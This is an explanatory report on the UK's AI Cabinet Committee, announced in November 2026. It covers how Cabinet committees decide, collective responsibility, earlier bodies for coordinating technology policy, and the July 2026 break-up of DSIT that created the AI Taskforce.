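# The UK's AI Cabinet Committee, announced in November 2026

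## What a Cabinet committee is and how it decides

On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on artificial intelligence, which he will chair, while giving evidence to the House of Commons Liaison Committee. The Prime Minister's Office published the news that afternoon in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham also wrote to the same MPs in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

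The Liaison Committee consists of the MPs who chair the Commons select committees, and one of its jobs is to question the Prime Minister. Burnham talked to it about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of his warning came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests such models and studies their risks. It has done so since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI had written to him about recursive self-improvement. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passage he read out, which describes this as AI building "more capable AI without any human involvement".

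### The Cabinet and its committees

The Cabinet is the group of senior ministers who, formally at least, govern the United Kingdom. The Prime Minister chairs it. *Cabinet*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes it as the senior decision-making body in government. No Act of Parliament gives it powers or a remit. It exists by convention, according to *The Cabinet Manual* (Cabinet Office, 2011), a guide to the rules of government for ministers and officials.

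Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, told Parliament in June 2026 that the manual was "significantly out of date" (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 2nd June 2026*, 2026), and the government hopes to publish a second edition in early 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). But Starmer singled out passages on matters such as general elections and the European Union. The chapter on Cabinet procedure is still the fullest public account, although a few details date from the coalition government of 2010 to 2015.

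The Guardian's graphic *All ministers who attend cabinet* (2026) shows 28 ministers in Burnham's team from July, including the Prime Minister. In 2011, the Cabinet met once a week while Parliament was sitting. A group that large, meeting that often, can't work through every proposal that affects two departments, so smaller groups of ministers, called Cabinet committees, do most of the work. The Cabinet Office says these committees can "take collective decisions that are binding across government". Their decisions have the same authority as those of the full Cabinet.

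The Prime Minister creates Cabinet committees, with advice from the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant. He chooses the chair and members and writes the terms of reference, the sentence or two that set out what a committee may consider. He can abolish a committee just as easily, according to the Institute for Government's *Cabinet committees*. In September 2026, MPs had to change the standing orders of the House of Commons to create a new select committee on business and science, whereas Burnham simply released an updated list of Cabinet committees. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) covered both.

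The AI Cabinet Committee will last as long as a prime minister wants it to. Some Cabinet committees last for years, such as the National Security Council, which has existed since 2010 apart from a short interval under Liz Truss. Prime ministers set up many others to deal with current issues: Theresa May created several for Brexit, Boris Johnson two for Covid-19, and Keir Starmer one in May 2026 for events in the Middle East.

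### From a department's paper to a binding decision

Suppose the minister for AI wanted a law requiring developers of frontier AI to report serious incidents to the government. The proposal would follow the steps in the Cabinet Office's manual.

Officials would first consider whether the proposal needs collective agreement. There is no definitive test, but a proposal normally goes to a Cabinet committee if it affects more than one department, if departments can't settle a conflict over it, or if it is likely to draw significant public criticism. An incident-reporting law would qualify on the first ground alone, since it would concern the ministers responsible for business, policing and national security. A few decisions stay outside this system, including the Budget, which the Chancellor shows to the Cabinet only on the morning of the speech, and ministers' rulings on planning applications,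 which they make alone.

The department would then take its draft to every other department with an interest. If the plan costs public money, the Treasury has to see it before the minister seeks collective agreement. Where the two departments disagree, the paper has to record the Treasury's view in terms the Treasury accepts, and the proposal will not go through unless Treasury ministers are content. If the plan might end up in court, ministers would usually also consult the Law Officers, the government's senior legal advisers.

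The next step is the paper, which should be concise, cover the benefits, disadvantages and risks, and make clear what ministers have to decide. The Cabinet Secretariat, whose civil servants work for the Prime Minister and the committee chairs rather than for any department, can refuse a weak paper or substitute its own note. Members should have the final version at least 48 hours before they meet. Senior officials from their departments may meet before the committee does, partly so that the Secretariat can warn the chair where to expect disagreement.

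The ministers' meeting has no quorum requirement, and few officials attend. An absent member can send a junior minister if the chair agrees, though the Prime Minister may forbid this for particular committees. The chair sums up at the end, and the minutes record that summary as the conclusion. This presumably gives a determined chair a good deal of influence over what counts as the committee's decision. The Secretariat circulates the minutes within 24 hours, without clearing them with the chair. Each minister must then make sure their department carries out the decision.

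A separate Cabinet committee manages the government's legislative programme and must clear every proposal for an Act of Parliament, including any public promise to legislate by a certain date. Even if the AI Cabinet Committee agreed the policy for an incident-reporting law, the bill would still have to compete with other departments' bills for parliamentary time.

Committees decide most proposals without a meeting, through an exchange of letters that Whitehall calls a write-round. The minister making the proposal writes to the committee's chair, copying in the Prime Minister, the other members and the Cabinet Secretary, and normally gives them at least six working days to reply. The chair collects the replies and writes back to confirm whether the minister has agreement, and on what conditions. If this doesn't produce a decision, the chair may call a meeting.

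Ministers and officials have complained about write-rounds for years. Under Starmer, officials said the letters could hold up a decision by several weeks even after departments had worked out their differences, according to PoliticsHome's *Whitehall Decision-Making Procedure Could Be Overhauled To Stop Delays*. Steve Baker, a former Conservative minister, called the process the "bane of every minister's life", but he also thought that scrapping it would leave ministers "blindsided" on matters in their own brief. Its defenders make roughly the same case, since somebody in the Scotland Office, for example, may spot that a clause won't work in Scotland.

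Reform has been slow. Ministers promised in March 2026 to speed up collective agreement, according to the Cabinet Office's *Ministers rip up consultation culture*, but in June they were still analysing options, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Collective Responsibility* (2026). In September, three of Burnham's senior ministers wrote to all their colleagues about faster government. Their letter, *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), covered public consultations, legal risk and judicial review but not write-rounds, so the old procedure is probably still in use.

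A minister who loses an argument in committee can try to take it to the Prime Minister or, if the Prime Minister so decides, to the full Cabinet. TheyWorkForYou's *Cabinet committee* describes the full Cabinet as the place for a final decision when a committee cannot agree. Burnham will chair the AI Cabinet Committee and also controls the Cabinet's agenda, so a minister who disagreed would have to persuade him to reopen a conclusion he had summed up himself.

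It is unclear how much Cabinet committees actually decide in their meetings. The Institute for Government has interviewed many former ministers, whose view of the committees is mostly poor; two called them a "waste of time". John Healey, a junior Treasury minister under Tony Blair and now Burnham's Chancellor, recalled very few committees taking decisions that had not essentially been prepared in advance. Committees can still be useful, because the procedure pushes departments to bargain before the paper circulates, and a scheduled meeting chaired by the Prime Minister gives them a reason to finish. But a committee can end up simply approving what has already been agreed, and whether it does depends largely on the prime minister.

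### Collective responsibility and secrecy

A few ministers can bind the rest because of collective responsibility, the convention that all ministers must support a decision once it has been made. The *Ministerial Code* (2010), the Cabinet Office's rulebook for ministers' conduct, expected them to "argue freely in private while maintaining a united front", and the 2024 edition still has a section on collective responsibility.

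A Cabinet committee's decision binds all members of the government, including ministers who were not at the meeting. The Prime Minister, John Major, confirmed this in 1992 in reply to an MP's question (Hansard, 1992). The culture secretary could therefore have to defend a decision on frontier AI without having seen the committee's paper on it. A minister who cannot accept a decision should resign.

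No statute enforces any of this. The House of Commons Library has observed that the convention depends on political reality at least as much as on constitutional principle, and it can stop working under a weak prime minister. In March 2019 eight Cabinet ministers voted against their own government's motion to request a delay to Brexit. One of them, Andrea Leadsom, stayed in post until June, according to the Institute for Government. A prime minister can also suspend the convention deliberately. In *Assisted Dying*, Burnham (2026) let ministers vote as they wished on a bill to legalise assisted dying, and told them that collective responsibility still applied to everything else.

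Extensive secrecy rules keep ministers' arguments private. Ministers must keep their colleagues' opinions confidential, including those expressed in letters. The minutes do not name most speakers. Ministers should not disclose whether the Cabinet or one of its committees made a particular decision, so the public may never learn which AI policies came from the AI Cabinet Committee.

The government normally publishes little about Cabinet committees. The Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* gives each committee's name, chair, members and terms of reference. The full terms of reference for Starmer's Middle East committee were "To consider the international and domestic response to events in the Middle East." The list does not include agendas, meeting dates or decisions. It also does not show who attended each meeting, because other ministers can attend "according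 to the agenda".

Governments can be slow to publish even the list of Cabinet committees. Starmer's government took three months after the 2024 election to publish its first. The Institute for Government notes that the government published no list between November 2020 and October 2021, although the press reported new committees during that period.

### Select committees, taskforces, advisory councils and regulators

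A Cabinet committee is easily confused with a select committee, which is a group of MPs from outside the government who scrutinise what ministers do. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, sent the minister for AI a list of questions about AI safety (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She gave him two weeks to reply and said she intended to publish his answer. A select committee can press and embarrass ministers in this way, but it can't instruct them. Sometimes it struggles to get a meeting. Another Commons committee complained that month, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, that AISI had left a meeting request from July unconfirmed for almost two months.

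A taskforce exists to get work done. The AI Taskforce, which Lord Vallance chairs, sits in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Burnham created that office in July 2026 from No 10 and core Cabinet Office functions. But "taskforce" is a loose term. Some past taskforces consisted of ministers, and it was never very clear how Starmer's "mission boards" differed from Cabinet committees.

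Of the five bodies, only regulators have legal power over companies, and they get it from Parliament. The Competition and Markets Authority, for instance, can act against large technology firms under a 2024 Act. Ministers do try to steer regulators. The campaign group Article 19 (2026) complained that the government had nudged the authority towards being open to big business. But when three ministers wrote to the financial regulators about AI in January 2026, Breeden and Woods (2026) replied on behalf of the Bank of England and its regulatory arm as one institution to another, in a public letter titled *The Bank and the PRA’s response to HMT, DSIT and DBT*.

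| Body | Who sits on it | Whom it binds | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet committee | Ministers the Prime Minister chooses | All ministers, and through them their departments | The Prime Minister and the Cabinet |
| Select committee | MPs outside the government | No minister or company | The House of Commons |
| Taskforce | Usually officials and outside experts, sometimes ministers | Nobody, unless ministers adopt its plans | The ministers who set it up |
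| Advisory council | Mostly outside experts | Nobody | The ministers it advises |
| Regulator | A board, with expert staff | Companies within its legal remit | Parliament, and the courts if a company challenges it |

Parliament cannot directly hold a Cabinet committee to account as a body. It can only do so through the committee's members, because ministers must explain their own departments' actions to Parliament. The Institute for Government's *Ministerial accountability* sets out this convention.

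A Cabinet committee has no legal power over AI companies. Ministers get their powers from Acts of Parliament, the common law and the royal prerogative (the Crown's remaining powers, most of which ministers now exercise), and sitting on a committee gives them no more. If the AI Cabinet Committee agreed that developers must report serious incidents, the decision would bind every minister, but companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind would not have to comply until Parliament passed a law or a minister used an existing power that covered the case.

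The Prime Minister's Office reported that on 30 November Burnham "asked" the companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models. Labour's 2024 manifesto had gone further, promising binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Two years later, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie urged a Burnham government to keep that promise. The AI Cabinet Committee could agree to bring in a bill to regulate these companies, but Parliament would have to pass it.

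## How earlier governments steered technology and AI from the centre, 2019 to July 2026

The AI Cabinet Committee has one close precedent, the National Science and Technology Council, a Cabinet committee that Boris Johnson created in 2021 and chaired himself. His successors abolished, revived and renamed it, and a House of Lords committee twice examined how well such arrangements worked. The Council covered far more than AI, but its history is probably the best evidence of what a prime minister gains by chairing a Cabinet committee on technology.

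### The National Science and Technology Council under Johnson

Johnson announced the council on 21 June 2021, according to The Engineer's *PM to establish new National Science and Technology Council*, as part of his plan to make Britain a "global science superpower". It became a Cabinet committee in October 2021, though some accounts date it from the June announcement. Neville-Rolfe (2022), answering a written question as a Cabinet Office minister in *National Science and Technology Council*, gave the October date and described the council's remit as "strategic advantage through science and technology".

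To support the council, Johnson set up an Office for Science and Technology Strategy inside the Cabinet Office and put Sir Patrick Vallance in charge. Vallance, already the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, also became National Technology Adviser. He is now Lord Vallance and chairs Burnham's AI Taskforce.

Vallance (2022), in *UK's quest to be a global science superpower*, explained that the council would take the strategic decisions, from research funding to what the government buys and how widely people use it. The office would act as the council's secretariat, prepare options for ministers and track the effect of the council's decisions. A team in the Government Office for Science would independently assess Britain's scientific strength and the potential of new technologies.

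Most Cabinet committees leave each minister to carry out decisions, but here a central office was supposed to check that they did. Vallance acknowledged that departments were responsible for most areas of science and technology and would lead the work, so his office could only help them coordinate.

The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee studied the new arrangements between February and July 2022. It liked the idea of the council but warned that without clearer remits the council and its office would become "just another layer of bureaucracy", according to UK Parliament's *Unfocused science and technology strategy risks “science superpower” becoming an empty slogan* (2022). Baroness Brown, who chaired the inquiry, said it was often unclear who was accountable for a policy or for delivering it.

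The peers also found that the council, which Vallance had said would propel science "to the heart of government business", had met only three times. Johnson was about to leave office when the peers reported in August, so they urged the next prime minister to make regular meetings a priority.

### Abolition, revival and two changes of name

The next prime minister abolished it. Over the following three years the council, or something descended from it, changed form several times:

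| From | Body | Status | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | National Science and Technology Council | Cabinet committee | Boris Johnson, Prime Minister |
| 23 September 2022 | None | None | None |
| 12 October 2022 | National Science and Technology Council | Inter-ministerial group | Kwasi Kwarteng, Chancellor |
| 3 November 2022 | National Science and Technology Council | Cabinet committee | Rishi Sunak, Prime Minister |
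| October 2024 (first published) | Science and Technology | Cabinet committee | Keir Starmer, Prime Minister |
| November 2025 | Digital and Technology | Cabinet committee | Keir Starmer, Prime Minister |

Liz Truss had sat on the science council as foreign secretary. Guernsey Press' *Prime Minister scraps science policy body in cabinet shake-up* (2022) reported that it was missing from her list of Cabinet committees less than three weeks after she became Prime Minister. The list had shrunk from 20 committees in October 2021 to six, and the National Space Council, which Johnson had also chaired, was gone too, so Truss may not have been singling out the science council.

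Liz Truss's government announced a "new" council on 12 October 2022, in a press release carried by Wired-Gov, *New National Science and Technology Council established* (2022). The Chancellor chaired it, and it had a lower status than the previous council. The science minister, Nusrat Ghani, confirmed that it would be an inter-ministerial group, according to Times Higher Education's *Kwarteng-led UK science council downgraded to advisory body* (2022).

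The lower status mattered because an inter-ministerial group can discuss and plan but can't bind the government. Neville-Rolfe explained on 1 November 2022 that if its members wanted collective agreement, they would have to seek it "in the usual way", through a Cabinet committee or by letter. Her answer was out of date two days later, because Sunak had become Prime Minister and taken the chair of the council himself, as Research Professional News' *Prime minister brings back top-level NSTC* reported. The council had disappeared and returned to the top level of government in six weeks.

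### Did the Prime Minister's chairmanship make a difference?

Nobody outside government can say how often the council met under Sunak. When peers asked in June 2023, the minister, Viscount Camrose, cited the convention of secrecy, according to Hansard's *Wednesday 7th June 2023* (2023). The Lords committee had obtained a figure for Johnson's council a year earlier, so the convention does not always keep this information secret, but it makes it hard to tell whether a committee meets regularly or hardly at all.

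The same debate did suggest a rough test of the council, over visas for scientists. British visas were among the most expensive in comparable countries, and applicants had to pay for several years of health cover in advance. The ministers responsible for science wanted to attract foreign researchers, but the Home Office ran the visa system. Baroness Brown hoped that other ministers would use the council to win the Home Office round. "Perhaps some heads will be knocked together", she said, adding that peers would be watching for signs of this.

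More than two years later, the visa costs remained. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Bleeding to death* (2025), a report on why British technology companies move abroad as they grow, treated this as a symptom of "wider dysfunction in cross-government coordination". But ministers under pressure to reduce immigration may have discussed the fees and decided to keep them, in which case coordination worked and the peers disliked the result. Such discussions are secret, so it is hard to know which happened.

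The peers concluded in 2025 that departments had found it difficult to coordinate in the past, especially when their priorities conflicted, despite the council and other bodies. They wanted a stronger body, a National Council for Science, Technology and Growth, that would include the Prime Minister and the Chancellor, meet often, and have resources and a standing similar to those of the National Security Council.

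The peers drew partly on the views of Lord O'Donnell, a former Cabinet Secretary, who doubted that a standard Cabinet committee could do the job. He preferred a group in which the relevant ministers sit alongside the agency heads or senior officials who have to carry out the decisions. His concern was that ministers can agree to something when nobody in the meeting knows whether it is feasible or has the job of doing it. Starmer's government had told the inquiry that its own Science and Technology committee, chaired by the Prime Minister, would support coordination. The peers welcomed this but said that such a committee must settle conflicts between departments and not act as a "rubber-stamping forum".

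Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who had worked on the 2022 inquiry, was even more pessimistic, telling the 2023 debate that Whitehall departments had only ever worked together properly twice, for the London Olympics and for Covid. He was surely exaggerating, but the Olympics had a deadline and Covid was an emergency, while "science and technology" has neither. A committee on AI might be better placed if ministers come to regard AI as urgent.

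Johnson also used a dedicated Cabinet committee for climate change, which he chaired, from 2019. By December 2023 climate shared a sub-committee with energy, under a broader committee on domestic and economic affairs, according to a Cabinet Office list in the Covid-19 inquiry's evidence. The Cabinet Office list of October 2024 had no climate committee, only a clean energy board chaired by a secretary of state rather than the Prime Minister. The lists do not show whether Johnson's chairmanship changed what departments did about emissions.

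### DSIT and the AI Safety Institute under Sunak

As well as restoring the council, Sunak announced the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023. This gave science a secretary of state in the Cabinet, as the Lords committee had recommended. The department's purpose included ensuring that "new and existing technologies are safely developed and deployed", according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*.

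DSIT also absorbed the office that Vallance had set up to support the council. Hansard records Camrose telling peers that the council would remain a Cabinet committee chaired by the Prime Minister. This was slightly awkward, because the council was still supposed to oversee the government's science and technology plan, but the staff who had prepared its options and followed up its decisions now belonged to one of the departments it was meant to coordinate. On the other hand, a department has a budget, permanent staff and a minister whose career depends on it, and Vallance's office had lacked at least such a minister.

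AI was one of the five "critical technologies" in the department's plan, along with quantum computing, engineering biology, semiconductors and future telecoms. DSIT published a white paper on regulating AI in March 2023. That year Sunak became interested in the risks of frontier AI, and his government formed a taskforce of technical experts to study them. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, part of DSIT, in November 2023, when Sunak hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

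AISI could tell ministers what a model was capable of, but it could not decide how the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Treasury should each respond. DSIT could not decide this either, because one department has no authority over another.

### How Starmer's government coordinated AI

Starmer kept and enlarged DSIT. Peter Kyle, his first technology secretary, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in November 2024 that he had brought the Government Digital Service, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for AI into the department to form a "digital centre of government" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024).

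Kyle did not want DSIT to oversee the government's digital projects alone, so he shared the role with the Chief Secretary to the Treasury and the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister. The three formed an inter-ministerial group, and at its first meeting they stopped departments from spending large sums on new digital projects without approval. Kyle gave the threshold as £5 million, but a correction to the transcript put it at £1 million for non-critical projects, with only disputed cases going to the three ministers.

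This small group ranked formally below a Cabinet committee, but it could hold up other departments' money, and it used that power straight away. The public record shows no equally concrete decision by the National Science and Technology Council. The comparison is a little unfair, because Kyle chose to talk about his group and ministers normally keep quiet about Cabinet committees. Still, the presence of the Treasury minister responsible for spending probably mattered more than the group's official rank.

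The Cabinet committee that replaced Johnson's council was much bigger. According to the Cabinet Office, Starmer's Science and Technology committee had 13 members in October 2024, including the foreign, home, defence, health and education secretaries and Vallance, by now a peer and the science minister. The committee's terms of reference were to consider science and technology "to drive the United Kingdom's economic growth and national security".

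Starmer had five Mission Boards alongside the Cabinet committees, for growth, clean energy, safer streets, opportunities and health. The most relevant secretary of state chaired each board, and Starmer held separate progress meetings. The minister who sat on all five boards told MPs in December 2024 that they were meant to overcome the "very enduring identity" of government departments, which survives changes of party and minister. His evidence appears in Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2024).

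Within a year the government had reviewed the whole Cabinet committee system and dropped the Mission Boards from the new list it published on 19 November 2025. Thomas-Symonds (2025), in *Mission Boards*, told Parliament that they had become "delivery-focused forums" which drew on outside experts and industry. In effect the government separated decision-making from delivery. In the Lords committee's report, published two weeks earlier, O'Donnell had recommended combining the two.

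The review also replaced the Science and Technology committee with one called Digital and Technology, according to the Institute for Government. By May 2026 the new committee had four members: the Prime Minister, the Chancellor, the technology secretary, and Starmer's chief secretary, who was also Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster. The home, defence and foreign secretaries had lost their permanent seats. The Cabinet Office gave the committee's remit as "digital transformation and technology".

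A committee of four is easier to convene than one of 13, and these four could probably settle most arguments about money. But the new remit no longer mentioned national security, and the ministers most concerned with AI-enabled cyberattacks or weapons were not regular members. Starmer's chairmanship was not unusual, since he chaired or co-chaired seven of the government's twelve committees and sub-committees.

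Day-to-day work on AI stayed with DSIT, often at a fairly junior level. In November 2025 Kanishka Narayan, then a minister of the most junior rank, wrote to the Lords committee about a large package of AI measures. The letter, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal and Boost Jobs* (Narayan, 2025), was almost entirely about growth. It listed a new zone for data centres in South Wales with about £10 billion of private investment, almost £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to back British companies, and up to £250 million for computing power.

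A month later a member of Parliament asked how the technology secretary was working with Cabinet colleagues to create a national AI strategy. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government already took a "coordinated, cross-departmental approach". He pointed to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's main AI programme since January 2025, and said that DSIT worked closely with colleagues across Whitehall. Asked about AI in public services, Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, said that the technology secretary regularly engaged with Cabinet colleagues. He also mentioned guidance for departments, a network of officials who share what they have learned, and pilot projects, some of them under the Prime Minister's name.

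Neither minister mentioned the Digital and Technology committee, which was then a few weeks old. This proves little given the secrecy rules, but DSIT had cited the committee's predecessor to the Lords inquiry.

Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, gave a similar answer in March 2026 when Lord Mair, by then chair of the Lords committee, asked what mechanisms she had for working across government. According to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026), she described good relations with the health and welfare departments and said that DSIT built trust through "deeds not words", by showing other departments how it could help them.

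Her approach suits a hospital or a jobcentre that wants better software, because both sides gain. It works less well where departments have opposing interests, such as over whether to regulate companies that the government also hopes will invest in Britain. Under Starmer, those questions would have had to be settled by the Prime Minister, in a Cabinet committee or through a write-round.

The centre sometimes took back a digital project. In October 2025 Starmer gave the Cabinet Office overall responsibility for the new digital identity scheme, including policy and legislation, and left DSIT to build it, according to UK Parliament's *Machinery of Government* (2025). He made no such change for AI as a whole, although he publicly backed the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. In his foreword to the plan's first progress report, he wrote that Britain should "not simply" respond to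 change but shape it.

The official lists of Cabinet committees from December 2023, October 2024 and May 2026 include no committee devoted to AI alone, and the terms of reference in the two later lists never mention AI, so Burnham's is probably the first. A short-lived committee could have gone unrecorded, because the update history of the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees* (2010) has a gap of almost 13 months between October 2024 and November 2025. But none of the ministers who were asked directly about AI coordination during that gap or just after it mentioned such a committee. DSIT kept the lead on AI until Burnham closed the department in July 2026.

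## The reorganisation of July and August 2026

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026 and began to break up DSIT the next day. *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026) reported that Baroness Smith, the Leader of the House of Lords, announced the changes in a written statement and said they would take effect at once where possible. Three departments now share DSIT's old work, and AI strategy has moved to a new office serving the Prime Minister.

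### The division of DSIT

DSIT's science responsibilities passed to the business department, but most AI policy went elsewhere. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Department for Business and Trade received a new name and DSIT's functions were to be "redistributed" across government. (The government first shortened the new name to DBIST and five days later to BIST, so both are in use.) Much of the press called this a merger. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* described DSIT's responsibilities as passing to DBIST under Jonathan Reynolds, who had already run the business department for Starmer's first 14 months. A Cabinet Office minister gave the Lords more detail on where each body would go, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

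| Work that DSIT used to do | New department | Senior minister |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, AI in the public sector, AISI | Cabinet Office | Louise Haigh |
| Science and innovation, UK Research and Innovation (the main research funder), the Sovereign AI Unit | DBIST | Jonathan Reynolds |
| Telecoms, online safety, the Government Digital Service | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Lisa Nandy |

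The Investment Security Unit, which screens foreign takeovers for risks to national security, moved in the opposite direction, from the Cabinet Office to DBIST.

The post of technology secretary disappeared, and Liz Kendall left the government. Under Starmer, Kendall could have settled a disagreement between AISI and the officials courting AI investors herself, because both worked for her. Now they work for different ministers, and ministers would have to resolve a serious disagreement collectively. This is probably the best practical argument for a Cabinet committee on AI, although Burnham did not announce one for another four months.

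It isn't clear whose idea the break-up was. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department* cited unnamed sources who said it began inside the Cabinet Office and Burnham's team then approved it. No 10 and DSIT refused to comment. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told the paper that civil servants at the centre of government had "always been a bit annoyed" about losing digital work to DSIT in 2024. But the Government Digital Service, the largest part of what they had lost, went to the culture department, so if the break-up was an attempt to regain that work, it only partly succeeded.

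### Kanishka Narayan's post

Burnham promoted Narayan from the most junior ministerial rank to Minister of State, with the title Minister for Artificial Intelligence, and placed him jointly in the Cabinet Office and DBIST. The official list, *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), says that he "will attend Cabinet".

Full members of the Cabinet are mostly ministers who run departments. Other ministers attend at the Prime Minister's invitation and can join the discussion without formally being members. Prime ministers use this arrangement partly because a 1975 Act limits the number of Cabinet-level salaries. Burnham's Cabinet has 23 full members, including himself, and five ministers who attend. The other four are the Attorney General, the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the housing minister, and the minister for relations with Europe and the devolved governments.

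The difference probably matters little in Cabinet meetings, since the Cabinet normally reaches decisions by discussion and seldom votes. It matters more outside them, because a secretary of state has a department with its own budget and officials, whereas Narayan is a minister in two departments that more senior ministers run. According to a staff profile from Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy, one senior private secretary covers AI for both Narayan and Reynolds and works across both departments, which shows how closely the two posts overlap.

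Burnham could have made Narayan a full member without giving him a department. Bridget Phillipson, for example, is a full member as Minister for Women and Equalities and reports to the Prime Minister, even though the equalities office belongs to the housing department.

Technology companies mostly liked the appointment. Mark Boost, who runs the cloud computing firm Civo, told ITPro that a minister with "Cabinet authority" would have real leverage over other departments. Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition, a lobby group, told City AM that abolishing DSIT was "clearly a bad thing", but that if anyone could make up for it in Cabinet, Narayan could.

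### The Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet

The OPMC includes No 10, the core of the Cabinet Office and No 10 North, a new office for devolution and regional growth. No 10 North is based in Heron House in Manchester, according to The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce*.

Dame Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary, leads the OPMC, and Louise Haigh was expected to provide its political leadership, according to Smith's statement. Haigh is First Secretary of State and the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office. An Institute for Government commission had recommended such an office in 2024, and Markson reported that the institute's chief executive, Hannah White, called the decision "long overdue".

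Burnham wanted a smaller centre of government that concentrated on his priorities, so he moved several functions out of the Cabinet Office, including fraud prevention and equalities, and gave routine services such as pensions and recruitment to a new agency. AI was one of the few subjects he moved in. He had just replaced all eight of the department's ministers, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation*, though Narayan was already familiar with AI.

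### The AI Taskforce

Burnham launched the AI Taskforce inside the OPMC on 24 July. Its main purpose is "the direction and implementation of the government's strategy on AI", according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Its remit is to "transform public services and unlock growth and prosperity across the country", and it leads efforts to get public bodies to use AI.

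The government took the Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce as a model, describing it as "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister". The comparison is rather loose. The taskforce had to find and buy vaccines that worked, and anyone could check whether it had done so. Transforming public services has no such clear endpoint, and most of the work would happen in hospitals, schools and police forces that the OPMC does not run. The Cabinet Office also credited Vallance with leading the taskforce, which he helped to create as chief scientific adviser, but Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired it in 2020.

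Sunak's government used the same model for the 2023 taskforce that became AISI. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. The taskforce started with £100 million and a mandate to lead research on AI safety, according to *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023). Burnham's AI Taskforce started with a much wider remit and no announced budget.

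Vallance, the Taskforce's chair, reports directly to the Prime Minister, while the unit itself reports to Romeo and Narayan. The Cabinet Office also said Narayan "will lead the Taskforce", but then on 10 August Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) named Ollie Ilott as its leader. A director general is a civil servant one grade below the head of a department.

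The government has not said how the three divide the work. Presumably Narayan makes the political decisions and answers for them in Parliament, Ilott manages the staff, and Vallance gives advice and takes problems to Burnham when a department won't cooperate. Vallance's direct access to the Prime Minister could be useful, but Burnham may hear different views from the chair of the AI Taskforce and the minister who leads it.

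Vallance is no longer a minister. His post as science minister ended on 22 July, two days before his new appointment, according to Government Technology's *Lord Vallance appointed chair of AI Taskforce*. He remains a member of the House of Lords but does not speak for the government there. When Narayan made a statement on AI policy to the Commons in October, Baroness Twycross, a junior Cabinet Office minister, made the same statement to the Lords. Vallance also chairs the Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor, a regional development partnership, so the AI Taskforce is probably not his full-time job.

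Ilott provides most of the continuity with DSIT, because he ran AI policy there for Kendall and now runs much of it for Burnham. He was AISI's founding director, and before that he worked in the Prime Minister's private office and led the strategy team of the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce. He became DSIT's interim director general for AI in August 2025, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. By June 2026 his responsibilities there included AI adoption, online harms, quantum computing, robotics and oversight of AISI, according to London Tech Week's *Ollie Ilot*.

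The July plans for the AI Taskforce included support from a Prime Ministerial adviser on AI, a post that Jade Leung held alongside her job as AISI's chief technology officer. In September the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would step back from both full-time roles at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser to the Prime Minister "in due course".

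The government does not appear to have published the AI Taskforce's budget or staff numbers, or any strategy in its name. It has disclosed more about a smaller body, the AI Economics Institute, which studies AI's effects on the economy. The Chancellor gave the institute £23 million in the 2026 Budget, according to *Employment* (Fookes and Western, 2026), a written answer to an MP.

### Safety in the AI Taskforce's remit

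The launch announcement gave the AI Taskforce no safety task. It came closest with a line about AISI's move and a remark by Narayan that Britain could use AI to "secure our country". Computer Weekly's *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* concluded that the unit appeared to focus on public services and growth. A few days earlier, on taking up his post, Narayan had written on X that AI's risks were "real" and that the public was right to worry about jobs and the pace of change, according to Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet*.

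By autumn the government was describing the unit's work more broadly. Leung's appointment gave it a security adviser. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that Britain had to pursue growth and better public services while "being resilient to [AI's] potential risks", and that the AI Taskforce was leading all of this work.

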